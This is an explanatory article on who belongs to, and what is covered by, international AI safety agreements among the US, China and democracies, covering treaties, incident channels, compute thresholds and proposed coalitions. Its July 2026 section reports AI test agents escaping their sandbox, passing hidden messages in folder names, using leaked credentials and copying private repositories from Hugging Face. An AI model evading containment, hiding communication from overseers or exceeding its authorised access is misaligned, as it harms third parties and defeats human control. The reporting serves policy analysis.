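# Membership and scope of international AI safety agreements among rival great powers

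## What membership and scope mean in an AI safety agreement

In an international AI safety agreement, states and sometimes companies accept common rules meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Existing agreements and declarations on AI have different members, and as of December 2026 no binding safety treaty includes both the United States and China. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has a convention on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord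 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes its subject as the security of AI supply chains. China has promoted its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Declarations from AI summits have more signatories. Washington and Beijing also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which was not yet working in mid-November.

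### Safety standards and the instruments that carry them

A safety standard is a rule about what a developer (a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI models) must do or demonstrate before it trains, runs or releases a system. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, suggested one in a September 2026 essay that the law firm Holland & Knight has analysed. If a model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software unaided at a given success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed tests of the model's behaviour before going further. The level of ability that triggers these extra duties is called a capability threshold. A standard is shared when several states or companies accept it, and the kind of instrument they use to do so matters a good deal.

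A treaty binds the states or international organisations that consent to it. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument is a treaty only if its makers intend to create legal rights and duties and have the power to conclude treaties, and if the text is in writing and governed by international law. A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible for the breach. The other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and after a serious breach they may suspend or end the treaty. Few treaties include any means of compelling a great power to comply, so in practice the main sanction is often that the other parties stop complying too. Treaties usually don't bind companies directly, so each party has to impose the rules on its own companies through domestic law.

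A political declaration records what governments intend. Governments often call a text a declaration because they do not want legal obligations, but some declarations are legally binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty. A government that ignores a purely political declaration may lose credibility and goodwill, but the other signatories gain no legal claim against it.

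A bilateral understanding involves only two governments and can be anything from a remark between leaders to a signed memorandum. When President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The public knows this because the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned it on television; VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not settled which decisions count. It is hard to say what would breach such an understanding, let alone what would follow. A more formal example is the memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries that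 the two governments agreed in September to sign, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

A company commitment binds, at most, the company that makes it. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators standing access to its systems and training processes. If it broke this commitment, no state would have broken a promise, and the consequences would come from customers, staff, investors and any domestic law on misleading statements. A joint promise by companies to slow development may be unlawful to keep unless a government mediates or grants a waiver. Holland & Knight warn that such an agreement among competitors could count as a restriction of output, which American antitrust law treats as among the most serious offences.

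### Membership, scope and coverage

Membership is the set of states, or in some agreements companies, that have accepted the rules. Scope is the set of systems, activities, persons and territories the rules apply to. Coverage is the share of relevant AI development that falls under the rules, given the agreement's membership and scope. People arguing about membership often confuse it with coverage.

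Suppose that ten developers of equal weight train the world's most capable models. Five are in state A, four in state B, and one in state C. An agreement of 100 states that includes B and C but not A covers five of the ten developers. An agreement between A and B alone covers nine, nearly twice as many, with 98 fewer members.

Scope can reverse the result. Coverage is roughly the share of development in member states multiplied by the fraction of that development the rules apply to. If the two-state agreement applies only to publicly released models, and half of the developers' relevant work is on models they keep in-house, its coverage drops from 90 per cent to 45 per cent. The 100-state agreement still covers 50 per cent if its rules apply to all development in its member states.

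(The equal weights are a simplification, and not a harmless one. Developers differ in size and in how carefully they work, and an agreement that reaches nine out of ten may miss the one whose model causes the accident. Coverage also says nothing about whether the rules are any good.)

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature leaves much AI activity uncovered, even in states that join it. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU has pointed to its own AI Act. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national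 security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The United States could therefore become a full party without changing its military AI or much of the unreleased work in its laboratories.

### How a state becomes bound

When a state signs an important treaty, it usually expresses willingness to continue the process but does not yet become a party. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still requires the signatory to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Signature alone binds a state to the treaty only if the treaty requires no further step.

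Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound, usually after approval at home. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president can sign an AI treaty that the country never joins. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but is used by a state joining a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. The treaty can allow accession by every state or only by those on a fixed list, and if it contains no rule, the negotiating states must agree on each newcomer. According to LexBlog, any state in the world may join the Council of Europe convention, but only with the unanimous approval of the existing members, so a single objection would keep China out.

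Even a state that has ratified a treaty is not bound by its main rules until the treaty enters into force. Many treaties require a set number of ratifications first, and some require that particular kinds of state be among them. The Council of Europe convention needs five, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. By autumn 2026, two years after it opened for signature, it had one, from the EU, which is not a member state. If the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all ratified, the total would reach five, but the convention would still not be in force because none of the five would be a member state. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", in which signatories gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before its institutions have begun to work.

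The drafters of an AI treaty could use the same device to reassure rivals that fear being bound alone. If the treaty took effect only once every state with a leading developer had ratified it, no such state would have to restrain itself while another raced ahead. But any one of these states could then block the treaty by not ratifying it.

### Frontier AI, open weights and training compute

Three technical terms recur when negotiators discuss scope. The first, frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, even though its abilities, and any dangers that come with them, have not changed.

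The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies. A rule that binds the developer can therefore govern the decision to publish, but it has little effect on what people in other countries do with the model afterwards.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written as FLOP. For today's language models, a common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. People who draft rules favor compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas no one can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But compute measures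 danger only indirectly, and it would have failed in one case during the events of July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model equipped to carry out tasks on a computer by itself.) OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without internet access.

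OpenAI's technical report describes how the seal failed. The agents could fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. They began leaving one another messages there in folder names, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in the store to reach the public internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the company's production workers (the programs that serve its datasets). They then copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had traced similar message traffic to the same test on 27 June and let the test continue. They noticed the new activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and made it public on 21 July.

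Press reports differ on how many agents took part. DW wrote early on of a single agent, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) of thousands on a secret message board, and Holland & Knight of about 1,200 that escaped their sandbox. The best count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 of these used the message board up to 13 July, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. "Thousands" is therefore right for the agents under test but too high for the message board, and the figure of 1,200 includes agents that communicated but did not join the attack. These figures are estimates,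 because the investigators' data missed a small part of the traffic and they relied heavily on AI agents, often unreliable ones, to read the large volume that remained.

The incident bears on scope because most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An agreement limited to products on the market would not have covered it. A threshold set in training compute would not easily have distinguished it from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale that played a much smaller part in the intrusion, because OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and for collaboration between agents, a difference that a count of operations does not measure.

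The Hugging Face incident bears on membership because other companies face the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents defying their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as its own. If so, an agreement among today's leaders would need a way to admit new members, or it would cover a smaller share of capable models each year. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that the solution required rules that everyone agrees on and that someone enforces uniformly.

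Governments and developers do not agree on who "everyone" should be, and five positions dominate the dispute:

1. The United States and China should agree first, since an agreement that lacks either of them leaves out a large part of frontier development.
2. Democracies should agree first, as in Amodei's plan, where companies in democratic countries coordinate on common limits before anyone attempts a verified agreement with non-democratic governments.
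3. There should be no global rules at all, in the view of the Trump administration, which opposes "any form of globalist regulation" while it builds coalitions on supply chains and talks to Beijing about particular risks.
4. Every state should have a say through the United Nations, because only a few states take an active part in the most important existing bodies, a gap that Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes amid hundreds of guides and frameworks.
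5. Membership should be open to any sovereign state, which is what China offers through WAICO while it objects to closed and exclusive groupings.

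## The view that the United States and China must agree first

American and Chinese companies make the world's most powerful AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). An agreement without both countries would therefore leave out some of the companies that make these models. Presidents Trump and Xi also seem to think their countries lead in AI. Trump said in May 2026 that Xi regards AI as a contest between the two, with all others well behind (Guldogan, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*, 2026).

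Coverage is only half of the argument, though. The other half is that neither government is likely to hold back its own developers while its rival's carry on. Some rough figures show why. They come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction if companies build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before they know how to control it. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Bringing China in therefore makes the pause about four times as long.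 (Both figures are guesses from 2025, and the first depends on the size of the American lead, which people dispute.)

Scher and colleagues want the halt to reach every country eventually, because they don't think two would be enough permanently. They want the United States and China to start it because they expect nearly all other states to follow two such influential countries. Nuclear history partly supports this expectation. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and almost every state has since joined. But China and France stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The holdouts were mostly states with their own weapons programmes, which is a reason to doubt that the third- and fourth-placed AI powers would follow the first two.

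### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in 2023 and authorised their officials to start talks. The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Neither side took on any obligation.

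In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders, so a president can keep the final decision and still rely on AI for both. The understanding was political, with no inspections and no test of what counts as human control. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on anything about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest.

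That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On the flight home from Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which guardrails, he cited the ones "that we talk about all the time" (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026). Four days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, gave a more modest account, saying the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They set no date for it, and Lim and Kok note that the two sides did not formalise the idea at the time.

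A few days before the September summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump seemed to rule out anything further. On the day of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that his guardrail was the Department of Justice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

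Both governments then published results. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "agreed to establish" a channel for SI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also prints the Chinese State Council's text, which matches the American one almost word for word but has "AI" in place of "SI". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, since "artificial" sounds fake to him, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

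These texts oblige the two governments to exchange views and, at some point, to set up a channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would pass on. Neither passage limits what developers in either country may train or release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a November speech in which Bessent sounded more ambitious. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, but this was not a commitment, and such an exchange would not oblige anyone to adopt the practices.

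Accounts differ on what the two sides agreed about AI at the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the two sides agreed only to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets the readout as a promise by both sides to cooperate more on AI, which goes a little beyond the English wording.

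The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The Chinese readout does not mention any guardrails, and the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting. Trump's statement is therefore the only source for them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. They should not be counted as an agreement yet, but they do mark a change for Trump, who had refused to discuss limits eight weeks earlier.

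AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, who made the understanding on military AI public, described it in two ways in the same sentence. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first, broader version would cover a drone choosing a target. Under the second, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of such choices to machines. Even the broader version might change little in practice, because a human could take part merely by approving what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

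Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese hospital instead. OpenAI would first have had to notice, which in the real case took eight days from the start of the intrusion. It would then have had to tell the American government, which would have had to decide whether the matter was serious enough to pass on. Finally, someone in Beijing would have had to receive the message and understand it, and this is the only step that a telephone line helps with.

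Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, a government may learn of an accident only from news reports or from the country it affected. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it.

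Choosing the threshold for sending a message is difficult. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If American agents copied a few private files from a Chinese company, that would call for a message under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm the people on duty with minor reports, while a high one might delay the first message until the damage was obvious, when it would mainly serve to explain that the harm was unintended.

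That use is still valuable. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the danger is miscalculation. The victim of a cyberattack can't easily tell a runaway agent from a deliberate operation. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government whose company has lost control of a system has good reason to say so, while one that ordered an attack has strong reason to lie and may even use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident.

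The earlier a government sends a warning, the more it is also likely to reveal about its companies' work. OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious messages between the agents two weeks before the intrusion. A warning then would have been the most useful, but it would have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased prototype and something of what it could do. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

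Past hotlines between the two countries do not inspire much confidence. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that an AI hotline's value would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it.

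Neither government has one body that can both negotiate about AI and evaluate models, so it isn't obvious who should staff the talks. The Treasury has led them for the United States, but the government's model testers work in the Commerce Department. He Lifeng, who led for China, oversees economic policy. China's Foreign Ministry handles the diplomacy, its internet regulator vets chatbots before companies offer them to the public, and several separate institutes test models for safety. Both countries had divided AI among ministries, as a matter of trade, security or internet regulation, before they had to negotiate about it as a whole.

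Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, told The Hill that the Americans sent technical experts to earlier exchanges to discuss safety, but their Chinese counterparts concentrated on export controls, Tech Times reports. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work from the countries' existing AI safety institutions or from new regulators. These staff would also need a way to reach the AI companies, because an agent's developer is probably the only party that can switch it off if it is still out of control. Lim and Kok identify the companies' absence from the plan as a gap.

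### A draft treaty with two states at its head

The most detailed plan for an agreement led by the two powers is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It goes far beyond anything either government has discussed. It is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using today's AI.

The draft's central rule would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released before the draft, took about four times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

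A second rule would support this one by barring anyone from keeping more computing power together outside monitored facilities than 16 H100 chips provide. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Running at half its peak speed, one H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Someone with a legal cluster of 16 could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks without being detected, but would need about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

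Developers could still make AI more capable by finding better training methods, which get more ability from the same amount of compute each year. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make compliance harder to verify. This may be its most intrusive part, because a better algorithm can begin as an idea in one person's head, whereas chips are large, expensive objects made in a handful of factories. Scher and colleagues would enforce the restriction through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

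The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on them. The coalition would take in as many countries as possible over time, but a country could join and accept all the limits without getting a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify for its leverage, because it is home to ASML, whose machines print advanced chips.

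With only two members, the council couldn't impose a rule by outvoting either of them, and presumably neither would join a council that could. But a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could stop the council from lowering a threshold when better training methods had made the old one unsafe.

To bring in other states, the coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face economic sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them. If a state or company still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues would hold non-members to the rules too, because they think a single successful project anywhere could kill everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower will find it hard to justify such measures against a state that never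 consented to the treaty.

They acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose beneficial AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its technological lead, verification might leak secrets, and the new controls could enable some authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and they offer a staged version that builds towards it from present conditions. The September dialogue and incident channel could be an early stage of that kind, or could equally lead to nothing further. McGuire said after the summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that the current relationship allows.

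### Containment, the American lead and everyone else

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety limits are a way to keep China behind. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls even as it invited Xi to talk. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department did move to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

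Supporters of a bilateral deal can reply that a common limit would also bind the leader, which has more to give up, but this is only partly convincing. If training stopped tomorrow, American companies would still have the best models and the United States would still have more chips, so a freeze could preserve the gap that China wants to close. An agreement would probably have to offer China something on chips, but in November Trump said he wanted to sell it only "older" ones. The incident channel is easier to defend. Sun argues that it requires no strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

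The United States has the opposite fear, of losing its lead. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. McGuire concludes from his experience of the Biden-era talks that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that its first priority is to catch up. If he is right, an agreement might slow American companies while Chinese ones quietly carried on.

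Bessent has instead treated the American lead as a reason to talk. In May he said that the United States could hold talks with China "because we are in the lead", which suggests that it should bargain now, before its position weakens. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could help each side understand the risks and could build some confidence. A lead also does not protect the United States from its own companies' accidents, and the prototype that escaped in July was American. The leader may find the incident channel lopsided, since the country with the most capable agents is likely to send more warnings than it receives. These points do not resolve the worry about cheating. Only verification could do that, and neither the September texts nor the Shenzhen understanding provides for any.

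Other states object that two governments would write the rules for all. This is a fair criticism of the draft treaty. The proposal explicitly says that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and a state with no seat on the council could face sanctions for breaking rules it had no part in making. The best defence of the proposal is that the council can grow and that every state benefits if the treaty prevents a catastrophe.

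The charge is weaker against an agreement in which the United States and China restrain only themselves. They do not need anyone's permission to test their own companies' models or to keep humans in charge of their own weapons. But a bilateral agreement can still leave other countries exposed. VOA reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. The channel agreed in September would not entitle Australia to a warning.

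## The view that democracies should agree first

Australia would probably get its warning under an agreement among democracies, since it would almost certainly be a member. Supporters of this approach want countries that already trust one another to agree on strict rules first and deal with their rivals afterwards. These countries can build on advantages that the United States and China mostly lack between them. Their courts can hold companies to the law, and several of their intelligence services already share secrets. Each government can also read its partners' newspapers and court judgments, so it needs less intrusive inspections to check that their companies are following the rules.

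Democracies also make nearly all the world's most advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and argued that Chinese developers stay close by evading the controls and training their models on American models' outputs.

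Anthropic thinks better enforcement could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best from that position. A developer with a rival just behind it is tempted to skip tests, and its government is reluctant to slow it down. With a long lead, both can be more cautious. China would also have more reason to bargain, provided the democracies were willing to offer some of what they were withholding.

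### Amodei's coalition and his three steps

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed safety rules for the United States and a coalition that would extend them to other countries. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Coalition members would adopt compatible rules, so that a developer would not face different tests in each country. They would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also use AI to defend one another, and would have to reject its use for repression.

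The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies but would not always require members to be democracies. It would later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Amodei wants to steadily increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

By September, Amodei had concluded that testing was not enough and that developers also had to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators standing, employee-like access so that they could check its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits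 to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, paying close attention to whether anyone could verify compliance.

The steps are ordered by how hard it is to get the necessary agreement, starting with the easiest. Anthropic could take the first step alone, and did. But Amodei says the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", and events have already departed from that order. The United States and China agreed in September to set up their incident channel, before the democracies had agreed on any limits. Amodei welcomed the channel in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also restated the third step more narrowly, as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line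 on export controls".

This plan depends heavily on the size of the democracies' lead. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. Like the solitary American pause that Scher and colleagues considered, a slowdown by democracies alone can gain only about as much time as the length of their lead. It might gain slightly more, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would presumably slow down a little if those models improved more slowly. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough for the year or two Amodei wants, but several months would not. So the democracies would need either a much longer lead than they had in May or an early agreement with China.

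Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A coalition that grew country by country would probably still be small by then.

### Altman's forum

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international forum to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, over lunch at their June summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that the United States might lead it. At the same lunch, Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios' *New global order* (2026) explains that he wanted democracies to stand together against authoritarian governments.

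Altman published his proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main passage, in which he proposes a US-led forum that sets accepted standards and impartially analyses capabilities and risks. The forum would also make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Governments and independent experts would sit on it, and it would keep developers from racing unsafely.

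Under this wording, a country qualifies by following the rules, whether or not it holds elections. Altman brings up democracy when he discusses who should govern AI developers. He writes that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", rather than a few companies in San Francisco (quoted in Reece, 2026). His models are global aviation rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. China takes part in all three. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had told reporters in May that China could join a global AI body too, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The company's position had changed considerably since 2024, when Altman called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI", according to Ma's *Sam Altman issues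 call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024).

OpenAI would admit more countries than Amodei at the start, but it seems to ask less of them. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements and incident reporting under American leadership. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that these standards would not automatically bring licensing, compulsory review before release or required approval. Amodei's rules would let a government stop a release. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

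Amodei's coalition would reward its members with chips, while Altman's forum would give them access to AI. That access could be valuable to a country with no frontier developer. But China, the most important outsider, has capable models of its own and needs chips more, so Altman's more open forum may have less to offer it.

### An allied project to build frontier AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes beyond common rules and considers a project in which the allies would build frontier AI together. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has in mind the United States and liberal democracies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, working with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory.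 He thinks the comparison misleading, because scientific projects of that kind have included rivals, and China could steal what it learned from a joint AI project. He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States leads that programme, and allies share the cost in return for graded access. (It has also become notorious for delays and overspending, as he admits.)

Members would share a bill that Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars if costs keep rising. In return, they could use the resulting model, either remotely or through a licensed domestic body that ran its own copy. Licensed bodies in member countries could also have the project's old chips once it had moved on to newer ones. Members probably wouldn't get a vote. Belfield expects the United States to consult its partners and then decide for itself, since voting could produce deadlock or leave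 it in the minority.

The partners would still have some influence because they could threaten to leave. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, several of them in allied countries, including the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. If Washington shut its allies out, they could in principle pool these resources in their own project. Belfield doubts that they would get far, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, but he thinks the possibility might still persuade Washington to include them properly.

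Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. He ranks it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The low feasibility ranking is a serious problem if the project is needed soon, because Belfield thinks institutions like this may take years or decades to build. He puts agreements with adversaries in the fifth and last phase.

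His account of that last phase is nevertheless one of the better arguments for starting with allies. China might fear that an American president would use advanced AI in a surprise attack, but such a plan would be harder to keep secret if several governments and companies had to go along with it. The project would also produce risk assessments and test results for its own members, and could show Beijing edited versions.

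### The network of AI safety institutes

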